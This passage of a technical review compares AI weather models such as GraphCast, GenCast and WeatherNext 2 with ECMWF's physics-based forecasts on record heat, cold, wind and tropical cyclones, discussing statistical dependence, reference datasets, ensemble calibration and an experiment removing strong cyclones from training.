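Many records can come from one weather event, so a large number of records does not mean a large sample. At 50° N, a heatwave over 500,000 square kilometres, about the area of Spain, covers roughly 1,000 quarter-degree cells. If each cell breaks its record once a day for five days, the heatwave adds 5,000 records. A model that predicts the heatwave's high-pressure system too far east will get thousands of them wrong because of that one error.

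A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n cases come in groups of m, and the average correlation between two cases in a group is ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Take the 162,751 heat records of 2020, in groups of 5,000, and suppose that the squared errors within a group have a correlation of 0.2. They are then worth about 160 independent cases.

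The 95% confidence bands of Zhang and colleagues use the number of grid-cell cases as the sample size. The band around an RMSE is

RMSE ± 1.96 × s / (2 × RMSE × √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the squared errors. If the RMSE is 2 °C and the errors follow a bell curve, s is about 5.7. With n = 162,751 the band is ±0.007 °C, and with n = 160 it is ±0.22 °C. Differences between leading models are often a few tenths of a degree, so the narrow band could make an accident of one heatwave look like a certain result. Zhang and colleagues also tried a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data at random many times, and got similar bands. That is no reassurance if it redrew single cases, because doing so makes the same assumption of independence.

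The study notes that one event may count many times across neighbouring cells and leaves the problem to future research. Its test with only the largest exceedance per month in each cell removes most of the repetition over time but none of it over space. The consistency of HRES's lead is better evidence than the uncertainty bands. HRES also led in 2018, in separate climate zones and in separate seasons, and a single heatwave could not have produced all of those results.

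### Tests that allow for dependence

Wessel and colleagues use two methods that treat the day, not the grid cell, as the basic unit. The moving-block bootstrap works as follows:

1. Average each model's scores over all land cells for every start date, so that a heatwave on that date counts once however many cells it covers.
2. Draw blocks of five consecutive dates at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many dates as in the original year. Five days is about the time that a weather system lasts.
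3. Compute the skill score on these dates, using the same dates for both models.
4. Repeat 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

Five-day blocks preserve most of the link between one day's errors and the next day's. With these blocks, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 24% at 72 hours when scored against HRES-fc0, with an interval of 23–26%. Blocks of one day and ten days led to the same conclusions.

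The Diebold–Mariano test asks whether the average difference between two models' scores could be chance. For each date, subtract model B's score from model A's. If d̄ is the average of these differences over T dates, the test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/T), with V = γ₀ + 2 Σ (1 − k/(L + 1)) γₖ.

Here γ₀ is the variance of the daily differences, γₖ is their covariance with the differences k days earlier, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L. Wessel and colleagues set L to the lead time in days plus three, which is six for a 72-hour forecast. A negative statistic favours model A. If there is no real difference between the models, the statistic lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

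Suppose that over 365 days the average difference is −0.015 and its standard deviation is 0.1. If the days were independent, DM would be −2.9, a significant lead for A. If the correlation is 0.6 between neighbouring days and 0.36 between days two apart, V nearly triples and DM becomes −1.7, so the lead is no longer significant.

Testing the difference also removes the variation that the two models share, which a separate band around each model's error includes. Both models face the same heatwaves, so a week that is hard to forecast raises both errors, and this shared variation cancels in the subtraction. The separate bands can therefore be wide and overlap even when the difference is nearly the same every day.

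Wessel and colleagues ran 420 such tests against the physics-based ensemble, covering three forecasting systems, two scores, seven thresholds and ten lead times. At the 5% level, about 21 would be significant by chance alone. All 420 remained significant after they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. However, the results are not independent, because every test uses the same year and largely the same heatwaves.

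| Method | Treated as independent | Dependence it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence band from the case count | Each grid cell at each time | Neighbouring cells and successive days |
| Five-day block bootstrap | Each block of days, for all land together | Links over weeks or months, such as dry soil |
| Diebold–Mariano test, 72 hours ahead | Days more than six apart | The same |

### What one test year can show

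All three methods describe uncertainty within the test year. They can't show how much a result would vary between years, because they use only data from 2022. Suppose an AI model's advantage averages 20% over many years, with a standard deviation of five percentage points between years. A single year might give 24% with an interval of 23–26%, which excludes the long-run average.

One year of data can show that a large global difference in scores did not come from a few lucky days. It is much weaker evidence about single regions, where a handful of heatwaves may account for most of the records. Wessel and colleagues warn that the events of 2022 strongly shaped their regional results, and that maps of the scores should therefore be interpreted with care.

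Shorter tests provide even weaker evidence. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which introduced Google's successor to WeatherNext 2, compares AI models on forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026, using both HRES-fc0 and station observations as reference data. This period contains only about eight five-day blocks, all in the northern summer, and the paper advises against reading much into the smaller differences.

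The test was short because the model had trained on data up to 30 June to learn from ECMWF's newly upgraded system. Training on recent years leaves fewer unseen years for testing, and each upgrade changes the analysis used as the reference. A tester who wants several years of records has to use an older version of the AI model or wait for more data.

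## AI and physics-based models compared on heat, cold and wind records

Before 2025, most tests of AI weather models on extremes used fairly mild thresholds. According to Zhang and colleagues, a common choice was the 95th percentile of the test data, because samples of rarer events were small. AI models often matched physics-based models on such events and sometimes beat them, particularly at longer lead times. Case studies of single heatwaves and storms gave mixed results. Zhang's team ran the first global test on records, and three more have followed, with designs that differ in almost every respect.

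| Study | Test years | AI forecasts | ECMWF forecast | Records | Grid | Main reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2018, 2020 | Single values from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi | HRES | Heat, cold and wind on land | 0.25° | ERA5 for the AI models, HRES-fc0 for HRES |
| Biegert and colleagues | 2020 | The same three, after a statistical fit | HRES, after the same fit | Temperature, wind, pressure and rain, land and sea | 1.5° | ERA5 for all |
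| Wessel and colleagues | 2022 | Ensembles from GenCast and WeatherNext 2 | Ensemble, raw and corrected | Heat on land | 0.25° | HRES-fc0 for all |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues | 2022 | Four ensembles | Ensemble | Heat, cold and wind on land | 1.5° | ERA5 for all |

### Single-value forecasts on the records of 2018 and 2020

Over all land data for 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature with a lower RMSE than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models did better than HRES on wind. But for heat, cold and wind records, Zhang and colleagues found that HRES had the lowest RMSE at almost every lead time up to ten days. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and narrowed after about day five. The pattern was the same in 2018, though that comparison excluded FuXi, whose forecasts were available only for 2020.

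The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, so in each case they were too close to ordinary weather. A constant offset cannot explain this, because the models' average errors over the whole year were small.

Zhang's team kept only the records that beat the old one by at least a given margin, then raised that margin step by step. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin, mostly because of increasing bias. HRES did much better. The preprint described its error as nearly constant for both heat and cold, but the published version describes it that way only for cold and reports a mild underestimate for heat and wind that grows with the margin. As the earlier bell-curve examples show, some underestimate is expected even from a forecast that varies as much as the weather, because no forecast is perfectly correlated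 with the outcome.

The AI models also forecast too few records. HRES forecast about as many as HRES-fc0 contained, with slightly too many heat records at short lead times. The AI models' forecasts of which cells would set records were positively correlated, so the models tended to miss the same events. Zhang and colleagues suggest that biases in the models' shared training data may be the cause. Three good estimates of the same conditional mean would also miss the same events, so this correlation does not distinguish between the explanations.

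Zhang's team chose records because they give a clear definition of weather outside the training data. If you plot temperature against wind speed for every August reading at one place, the training data form a cloud of points. One definition counts a case as outside if it lies beyond the smallest convex shape that encloses the cloud. Finding that shape takes too much computation when there are many variables, so the team used a stricter rule, under which a case is outside only if at least one variable goes above its previous maximum or below its previous minimum.

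However, the rule describes the weather at the time of the record, while a network extrapolates from its input. The starting state of a two-day forecast may be unremarkable, and the forecast may move outside the range of the training data only in its last few steps. The records therefore test extrapolation less directly than the definition suggests.

### How Zhang and colleagues defend the result

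Scoring only the records could favour forecasts that exaggerate, so the paper includes several checks for this. In one, overall RMSE is similar for all the models, which rules out gross exaggeration by HRES. A smaller difference between the models would still be enough to change the ranking, as the earlier comparison of a conditional mean with a full-variability forecast showed.

HRES still outperformed the operational GraphCast in cases where both forecast a record. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check for 2020 on a coarser grid, using the standard versions of the AI models. For heat, the AI models had lower error against ERA5, but HRES had lower error against HRES-fc0.

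HRES also had better precision-recall curves than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi for all three kinds of record at all lead times. This finding is the hardest to explain by averaging alone, because shifting each model's forecasts up and down, as the curves do, should undo much of the damage that averaging does to a well-informed forecast. But the main comparison scored each model against its own reference. When Van Velthoven's team used a score that combines precision and recall, the temperature rankings changed with the dataset that defined the records.

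The last check tested the models against a common reference, HRES-fc0. HRES still led, though errors it shares with that dataset could have helped it in the first day or two of the forecast.

Public accounts of the result were simpler. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), where Zhang works, co-author Sebastian Engelke of the University of Geneva said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. Fischer called the study a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who was not involved in the study, told Tandon that the three AI models belong to an "older generation" and that newer ensembles are claimed to capture extremes better.

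Zhang and colleagues limited their comparison to single-value models. In a talk in May 2026, they said they were evaluating probabilistic AI forecasts. A month later, Dumé (2026) reported in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that the team suspected those forecasts would have similar trouble with extrapolation.

### The same forecasts after a statistical fit

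Biegert and colleagues measured how much information each single-value forecast gives a user who knows its typical errors. They converted the 2020 forecasts into probability distributions with the order-preserving fit described earlier, then scored the part of each distribution beyond the old monthly record. GraphCast beat HRES on every kind of record (high and low temperature, high and low pressure, strong wind and heavy rain) at every lead time tested, from one to ten days. FuXi generally did about as well as GraphCast, and Pangu-Weather was competitive on wind and low pressure.

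The advantage varied across the map. For values above the 99th percentile, FuXi had the best score in 28% of combinations of place, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26% and HRES in 19%. For wind, each of the four models scored best in many places. The percentages do not account for whether the differences between models are statistically significant.

Unlike Zhang, Biegert's team scored every model against ERA5 and scored the information in a forecast instead of the forecast as issued. The team's results for records also depend on fits made with hindsight, as explained earlier.

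Biegert's team also compared GraphCast's score after the fit with the actual score of GenCast, the ensemble model from the same company. The two scores varied together across places and lead times, although the fitted score was slightly too optimistic. The team therefore predicted that AI ensembles should be able to beat physics-based ensembles on extremes. The studies of October 2026 tested that prediction.

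The companion study on the records of 2022, which Biegert and colleagues summarize in *Can we trust evaluations of AI weather forecasts for extremes?*, gives a less one-sided picture. One of its authors is probably Zhongwei Zhang, who also worked on the opposing study. It compares HRES with Aurora and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. After the statistical fit, HRES was still the best at short lead times but no longer led consistently at longer ones. Biegert and colleagues attribute the differences between scoring methods mainly to miscalibration (forecasts that are systematically too high or too low), and much less to how well the models tell extreme days from ordinary ones.

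### Ensembles on the record heat of 2022

Wessel and colleagues compared only ensemble forecasts, not single-value ones. They evaluated GenCast and WeatherNext 2 against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on every land cell in 2022, using forecasts from 12 to 120 hours ahead.

They also added a statistically corrected version of the ECMWF ensemble, because weather services rarely publish raw output. The correction, called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), replaces the 50 runs with a bell curve. If m is the average of the runs, s² their variance and d the day of the year, the curve has the mean

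μ = a + b·m + c₁ sin(2πd/365.25) + c₂ cos(2πd/365.25)

and the variance

σ² = γ + δ·s².

The constant a removes a fixed offset, b stretches or shrinks the forecast, and the sine and cosine terms remove errors that change with the season. In the variance, γ sets a minimum uncertainty and δ scales the spread of the runs. Wessel's team estimated these numbers separately for each cell and lead time from the forecasts of 2018 and 2019. They found a, b, c₁ and c₂ by least squares, then fitted s² to the squares of the remaining errors to get γ and δ.

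Suppose the runs average 36 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the old record is 39 °C. A bell curve then gives a 0.1% chance of a record. If the ensemble's past forecasts for that season were 1.2 °C too cool, and b = 1, γ = 1 and δ = 1.25, the corrected curve has a mean of 37.2 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, which raises the chance of a record to 11.5%. Most of this change can come from errors in two years of quite ordinary weather, which the bell curve extends into the tail whether or not the real tail has that shape.

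The results for heat records, with HRES-fc0 as the reference, were:

| Measure | WeatherNext 2 | GenCast | Corrected ECMWF ensemble | Raw ECMWF ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over the raw ensemble, 72 hours ahead | 24% | 21% | 14% | |
| Observed records divided by forecast records, 72 hours ahead | 0.97 | about 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Records above every member, 12 to 120 hours ahead | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

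The threshold-weighted CRPS gave much the same ranking. WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw ensemble by 22–24% from the 90th percentile up to records. GenCast's improvement grew from 16% to 20% over the same range, while correcting the raw ensemble gave an improvement of 11–12%. The AI models were significantly better than the corrected ensemble in 279 of 280 tests. The exception was GenCast's Brier score for the 90th percentile 12 hours ahead.

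A ratio of 1.48 means that the raw ensemble's probabilities for records were only about two thirds as high as they should have been. Much of this shortfall comes from overconfidence. In a reliable ensemble, the spread of the runs matches the typical error of their average. In ECMWF's 2022 ensemble, the spread was only 65–70% of that error at short lead times and about 88% five days ahead. The correction overshoots, with a ratio of 0.72, so its probabilities for records are about 39% too high. Wessel and colleagues suggest that the bell curve's tail is too heavy for record heat, which fits the earlier point that temperature often has a finite upper limit.

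The advantage also varied by place. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by 31–32% over Asia, but by 9–12% for records in Australia and the southern extratropics, where GenCast improved it by only 1–2%. For the 99th percentile, the AI models' advantage over the raw ensemble shrank from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days.

The test is slightly easier for the AI models because its old records come from 1979 to 2017, while WeatherNext 2 trained on data up to 2021. In an unchanging climate, about 9% (4 in 44) of the 2022 values that beat all 39 baseline years would fall short of the highest value from 2018 to 2021, so they would not be new to the model. Warming probably raises that share. Van Velthoven's team avoided the problem by extending the baseline to 2021.

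### Records that no member reached

The share of records above every ensemble member is easy to understand and shows the largest contrast in the table. But it includes only cases where a record occurred, so it has the same flaw as records-only RMSE.

In the earlier example, the forecast mean is 37 °C, the true standard deviation is 2 °C and the old record is 40 °C. If the temperature reaches 42 °C, there is a 73% chance that all 50 members of a perfect ensemble stay below it. Doubling the spread cuts that chance to 0.4%. The wider ensemble scores far better on this measure, although it gives a 23% chance of a record when the true chance is 6.7%.

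The corrected ECMWF ensemble misses as few records as the AI ensembles do, but it forecasts too many and has a worse Brier score than either of them. A low miss rate alone is therefore weak evidence of skill.

Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records, so the target miss rate is not zero. On the 37 °C day, a perfect 50-member ensemble would miss about 28% of the records that occur, compared with about 3% if the mean were 41 °C. The raw ensemble's miss rate of 39–45% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how predictable the records were. Its ratio of 1.48 is better evidence of a problem because it is calculated from all cases.

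### London, Paris and Brussels on 19 July 2022

All three cities passed their old records at noon UTC on 19 July 2022. Wessel and colleagues tracked forecasts for these cities from 108 to 12 hours ahead.

In London, the physics-based and AI ensembles gave similar forecasts 108 hours ahead. As the day approached, the ECMWF ensemble narrowed around a temperature that was too low, so its smaller spread was a misleading sign of certainty. At 84, 36 and 12 hours ahead, all 50 of its members were below the observed temperature. The AI ensembles, especially GenCast's, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

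All the models predicted the heat in Paris, though the AI ensembles reached the right temperature earlier. In Brussels, the AI ensembles' forecasts were too hot at first but later became accurate, while the ECMWF ensemble's forecasts were too cool at every lead time shown, with or without the statistical correction.

The case illustrates the overconfidence that the global figures measure. It cannot show which model is better, because the cities and date were chosen for the records broken there.

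### Cold and wind

Wessel and colleagues tested only heat. Van Velthoven and colleagues filled much of that gap with four AI ensembles, again for 2022. Two of them, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast, are research models that run on a 1.5-degree grid. WeatherNext 2 is the same model that Wessel's team tested, and GenCast-mini is a small version of GenCast with 32 members. These are the improvements in the threshold-weighted CRPS over ECMWF's ensemble two days ahead, with ERA5 as the reference:

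| Model | Cold, all records | Cold, depth above 2 | Wind, all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchesWeatherGen | 40.6% | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| U-Cast | 38.3% | 29.1% | 16.1% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 33.7% | 41.5% | 15.7% |
| GenCast-mini | 35.2% | 29.5% | −29.1% |

The AI models' improvements for heat ranged from 18% to 34%. Ten days ahead, they fell to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. Results for wind were less consistent. ArchesWeatherGen beat the ECMWF ensemble at every depth up to 2 and every lead time, but U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 did worse than the ensemble on deep wind records at longer lead times, and GenCast-mini did worse throughout. Over all wind cases, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast were about 19% worse than the ensemble, so relative to it they did better on record winds than on ordinary ones.

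The AI advantage on heat grew with depth, from 18–34% for all records to 55–62% for those with a depth above 2. This increase is uncertain because only 28 cases were that deep, and they may come from a few heatwaves. Much of the increase also comes from the ECMWF ensemble forecasting these deep heat records about eight times too often. This seems to contradict Wessel's finding that the same ensemble forecasts records too rarely. The likely reason is that the thresholds come from ERA5, so wherever ECMWF's newer model runs warmer than ERA5, it will pass deep thresholds that ERA5 does not. Van Velthoven and colleagues accept that part of the AI advantage may reflect this mismatch.

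In a breakdown of the scores for heat records two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain over the ECMWF ensemble came from days without a record, when it gave a record less probability. When a record did occur, it was no better than the ECMWF ensemble. For cold records with a depth above 2, the gain came from the records themselves, where WeatherNext 2's average penalty was 0.38 °C, against 0.74 °C for the ECMWF ensemble.

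Switching the reference to HRES-fc0 removed much of the AI ensembles' lead. ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, which are trained on and initialized from ERA5, were generally worse than the ECMWF ensemble at the old heat record, though most did better than it at greater depths beyond the record. For cold records, ArchesWeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 kept their advantage throughout. For wind records, only WeatherNext 2 was clearly ahead. The evidence for AI ensembles is therefore strongest for cold records and for models whose training data matches the reference, and weakest for wind records.

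### How much averaging explains

Averaging must explain part of the gap that Zhang's team found between AI and physics-based models, since the AI forecasts were biased towards ordinary values on heat, cold and wind records. But averaging should have little effect at the shortest lead times, when forecasts are very accurate, and the gap was widest there.

This example uses the earlier bell-curve assumptions to estimate the size of the problem. Temperature at one location has a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the day in question is 12 °C warmer than average. The AI model forecasts the ideal mean. HRES forecasts vary as much as the weather does, and their RMSE over all days is 10% higher than the AI model's.

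| RMSE over all days, AI and HRES | AI error on the extreme day | HRES error on the extreme day | HRES's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.1 °C | 1.2 °C | 1.2 °C | less than 0.1 °C |
| 2.0 and 2.2 °C | 3.5 °C | 2.8 °C | 0.7 °C |
| 3.0 and 3.3 °C | 7.0 °C | 5.1 °C | 2.0 °C |

Under these assumptions, HRES's advantage grows as forecasts get worse, the reverse of what Zhang's team saw. But the 10% difference in overall error is only a guess, and HRES may fall further behind at long lead times. If its overall error were 41% higher, like that of a run drawn at random from a perfect ensemble, the AI model's error in the last row would be about 0.6 °C smaller than HRES's. So averaging is compatible with a gap that narrows after day five, but it does not easily produce a wide gap on day one or two. Even if HRES matched the AI model's overall error of 1 °C, it would lead by less than 0.2 °C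 on the extreme day.

For temperature, the reference data are a more likely explanation, since scoring HRES against its own starting states helps it most at short lead times. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 comparison two days ahead on their coarser grid, keeping the forecasts and the records fixed and changing only the reference. All three AI models had a lower RMSE than HRES on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, but HRES was best when the reference was HRES-fc0. The ranking also reversed over all cases, so the effect is not specific to records.

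This does not show that the AI models are better at short range. Scoring against ERA5 favours models trained on it, just as scoring against HRES-fc0 favours HRES. The companion study by Biegert and colleagues started every model from the same state and used a fit that removes most of the effect of averaging, and HRES still ranked first at short lead times. HRES may have a small real advantage there because of its finer grid, or it may share errors with the analysis used to score it. Scoring against station readings could help separate these explanations, but none of the four studies did this for single-value forecasts of records.

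For wind, by contrast, HRES had the lower error on observed records in the rerun for every combination of references and every lead time. Averaging is a more plausible cause here, even at short range, because wind is harder to predict. If wind speed has a standard deviation of 2 m/s and the forecast error is 1 m/s, a quarter of the variance is unpredictable, and an ideal mean forecast falls short by 1.5 m/s on a day 6 m/s windier than average. Averaging also fits the earlier result that the AI models did better against ERA5 when both types of model forecast a wind record.

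Zhang's team proposed another explanation, that AI models cannot forecast beyond the range of their training data. If ensembles had this limit, they should forecast too few records, with margins that are too small. In Wessel and colleagues' test, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast forecast heat records at nearly the right frequency, with well-calibrated margins. In Van Velthoven's, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, whose training data end in 2019 and 2018, forecast the deepest heat records more than twice as often as they occurred, the opposite of the error such a limit would cause. These are few cases, but so far they don't suggest that ensembles have this limit for heat. A single-value network could still have such a limit, since none of these tests separates it from the effect of averaging.

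### What the 2026 studies leave untested

AI ensembles have not yet been tested on a fine grid for cold and wind records. A 1.5-degree grid cell is about 170 kilometres from north to south, which smooths out the narrow peaks where wind does most of its damage and where AI models seemed weakest. None of these studies scored ensemble forecasts of cold or wind records against station readings, or compared them with a statistically corrected physics-based ensemble. That correction removed more than half of WeatherNext 2's lead on the Brier score for heat records, so it could matter as much for cold and wind.

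Both ensemble studies use data from 2022, including the same heatwaves, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also test ECMWF's ensemble as it was that year. ECMWF has since given it a finer grid, which may have narrowed the gap. None of the four studies includes AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model, and as of June 2026 Zhang's team had not published its evaluation of probabilistic AI forecasts.

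## Storms, heavy rain and extremes held out of training

A heatwave can break records in thousands of grid cells over several days, and every year brings enough heatwaves to compare models. Storms and downpours provide far less test data. A hurricane's worst winds cover a small area for a few hours, and a cloudburst can be narrower than one grid cell. Many cells go decades without a direct hit, so their wind and rain records probably come mostly from ordinary rough weather. A global grid has plenty of such records, but they may be a poor test of how well models forecast the storms that do most of the damage.

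For those storms, the sample size is the number of storms. An experiment described below found only 20 tropical cyclones of the strongest class in six years of ERA5 data. With 20 storms, one model must beat another on at least 15 for the result to be significant at the 5% level. The reference data are also weaker for these storms. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues note in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) that ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Researchers therefore rely on studies of single storms or small groups, and on experiments that control the data a model is trained on.

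### Single storms

Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies that compare AI or hybrid forecasts of extremes with physics-based ones. Only a handful deal with records. In the storm studies, the AI models often get the position and timing right but make the event too weak:

| Event | Where the AI models did well | Where they fell short |
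|---|---|---|
| Rainfall in Henan, China, July 2021, which broke the national hourly record | GraphCast located the rain better than HRES and, a few days ahead, timed it better | GraphCast's rain total was too low even in forecasts that started as the rain began, and HRES came closer |
| Cold front over the US High Plains, December 2022, with a fall of 13.8 °C in 10 seconds and more than 34 °C in 12 hours | Three to four days ahead, they had better timing and location than physics-based models, which moved the front too slowly | They did not reproduce the extreme temperature contrast |
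| Hurricane Helene, 2024 | Three models matched the track forecast of GFS, the US physics-based model | Their low-level winds were too weak, and those of GFS were not |
| Typhoon Bebinca | Smaller track error than a regional physics-based model | Worse intensity |

The broad winds that steer a storm are common in the training data, but its peak depends on a core that may be only tens of kilometres wide. If the core's position is uncertain, a model that averages over the possible positions flattens the peak, as in the earlier heat ridge example.

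The researchers who studied the cold front suspect that the AI models got its timing right because they had learned how fast fronts usually move. If so, relying on typical behaviour would hurt the models when a storm does something unusual. Typhoon tracks give some support for this. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023.

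The choice of score also affects how models compare. For atmospheric rivers, bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain when they reach land, Messori and colleagues report that AI models matched or beat HRES on average error in moisture transport. But when researchers used software to find the rivers in each forecast map, HRES scored better on detection, especially in the first few days, and the AI models' rivers were too small, too weak and too smooth. Along the US West Coast, the AI model Aurora had low errors for individual variables but the worst river detection of the models. The software may favour HRES, though, because its developers designed much of it for physics-based models and reanalyses.

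### What choosing famous storms does to the evidence

Researchers usually study a storm because it was severe, so their studies rarely include storms that stayed weak. A model that makes every storm too strong can therefore look excellent in these studies. This problem is called the forecaster's dilemma.

A storm also gets more attention when the official forecast misses it. Official forecasts have long relied mainly on physics-based models, so a collection of famous surprises will tend to make those models look worse than they are. The two effects work in opposite directions, and a reader usually can't tell which is larger in a given set of cases.

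Studies of the same event can also disagree. For the winter storm that froze Texas in February 2021, one study in the review found that Aurora matched GFS one day ahead but fell increasingly behind it out to day seven. Another found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat HRES at several lead times. Both can be right, because they compared different AI models with different physics-based models, but neither is a good basis for predicting how AI models will do in the next winter storm. The Norwegian AI model Bris had beaten ECMWF's model on strong winds over Norway as a whole, but it missed the strongest winds near the centre of the windstorm Poly.

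Messori and colleagues conclude that physics-based models generally remain better at predicting records and the magnitude of very intense events. Their review excluded preprints, but they mention contrasting results on records from studies that had not yet passed peer review.

### Tropical cyclones from 2021 to 2025

A larger set of storms reduces the role of chance. Chalumeau and colleagues studied all 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength (sustained winds of at least 64 knots, or 33 metres per second) in 2021–2023 and 2025. For the earlier years they tested GenCast and FourCastNet 3, an Nvidia model, both trained only on ERA5. For 2025 they tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, and a version of GenCast, both with extra training on HRES-fc0. Each forecast began about 12 hours before the first reported wind speed and ran for 15 days, with 49 or 50 members per model.

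The team scored the storm's position in three steps:

1. Find the storm's centre in each member at each lead time.
2. Spread each centre into a small bell curve on the map and average the curves, which gives a probability map.
3. Take minus the logarithm of the probability density at the place where the storm really was. Lower is better.

Unlike the error of the average track, this score can distinguish an ensemble whose members follow two separate paths from one whose members fall halfway between them. The table shows how often one model had the better score.

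| Comparison | 2021–2023, 106 storms | 2025, 41 storms |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast better than ECMWF's ensemble | 68% | 78% |
| FourCastNet 3 better than ECMWF's ensemble | 58% | not tested |
| FGN better than ECMWF's ensemble | not tested | about 90% |
| FGN better than GenCast | not tested | 61% |

If two models were equally good and the storms were independent, a split as uneven as 61% in 41 storms would occur about one time in five, so FGN's lead over GenCast could be luck. Its lead over the physics-based ensemble is too large to be luck. WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) likewise reports that Google DeepMind's model had the best track forecasts of the 2025 Atlantic season and beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecast at nearly every lead time.

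The AI models did worse on intensity. For 2025, FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak wind at short and intermediate lead times, while the average error of ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10%. The extra training on HRES-fc0 did not remove this weakness, and the AI storms' winds and pressures remained closer to those in ERA5. The storms were otherwise realistic, with stronger winds accompanying lower central pressure almost as consistently as in HRES-fc0 (rank correlations of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88).

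This test also selects storms by outcome, because it includes only those that reached 64 knots. An ensemble that turned every tropical disturbance into a hurricane would not be penalized for its false alarms. Even a perfect ensemble would look somewhat too weak on such a set, and more so at longer lead times, when fewer of its members would predict that the storm would strengthen. But the AI models' shortfall was clearest at short and intermediate lead times, so selection is unlikely to be its main cause. The location score also leaves out members in which the software found no matching storm, which in 2025 were about 21% of FGN's members and 34% of those of ECMWF's ensemble.

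Hurricane strength is also a much lower threshold than a record. The training data included many storms of that strength, so the test measures skill on rare weather rather than unprecedented weather.

### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

A controlled experiment can create unprecedented weather by deleting it from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an earlier single-value AI model from Nvidia. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical data. The team measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms, and made five training sets from ERA5 for 1979 to 2015:

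| Training set | What the team removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every global snapshot with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, a quarter of the data |
| Random | A random quarter of the data, but none of the strong cyclones |
| No strong cyclones in the western Pacific | Snapshots with a pressure below 988 hPa there |
| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Snapshots with a pressure below 988 hPa there |

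The 988 hPa threshold corresponds roughly to Category 3 on the five-step hurricane scale. The team trained five copies of the network on each training set, each starting from different random numbers. The 20 test storms, from 2018 to 2023, stayed below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours, which the team treated as Category 5. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

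The networks trained on the full and random sets somewhat underestimated the storms' strength but followed their development fairly well. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all of their 255 forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hPa, about a day late. In forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones, Lee's pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

The same thing happened over all 20 storms. When a forecast started a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, these networks strengthened it for about a day and then nearly stopped, barely getting below 980 hPa. That is about 8 hPa beyond the limit of their training data, while the real storms went at least 18 hPa beyond it. When a forecast started a day after the storm reached 988 hPa, with the storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, the networks weakened it back towards the range seen in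 training. This looks like the soft cap that Zhang and colleagues suspect in AI forecasts of records.

Unlike scores on real records, this experiment can distinguish such a cap from the effect of averaging. All the networks had the same design and training objective, so averaging should affect them similarly. The random set also rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause, which leaves the absence of strong cyclones from training.

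The networks trained without strong cyclones matched the others on global and tropical weather, on Category 1 and 2 cyclones, and on cyclone tracks. A developer who looked only at those scores would not know that the model would predict a moderate hurricane in place of a devastating one.

These networks' training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but those examples did not help the networks with tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get it from condensing water vapour, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

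Training on strong cyclones from one ocean helped networks forecast those in another. Networks trained without strong cyclones from either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic still forecast that every test storm in that ocean would strengthen, often to pressures well below 970 hPa. Their forecasts were usually worse than those of networks trained on all the data, although the results were similar for three of the 13 western Pacific storms. The remaining gap may only reflect the smaller number of strong storms in training, since about half of the cyclones removed to create the training set without any strong cyclones were from the western Pacific.

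The experiment has several limits:

- FourCastNet is an older model that the team chose partly because it was cheap to train. Each copy still took about seven days on four graphics processors, or roughly 700 processor-days for all 25.
- The ensemble came from altered starting states. The networks did not learn to produce a spread of outcomes, as GenCast and FGN do. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to other AI models because they learn in much the same way, but they call this speculation.
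- Deleting every storm from Category 3 upwards leaves a much wider gap than a typical record does. A model that fails 18 hPa beyond its training data might manage 3 hPa.

### Dubai, April 2024

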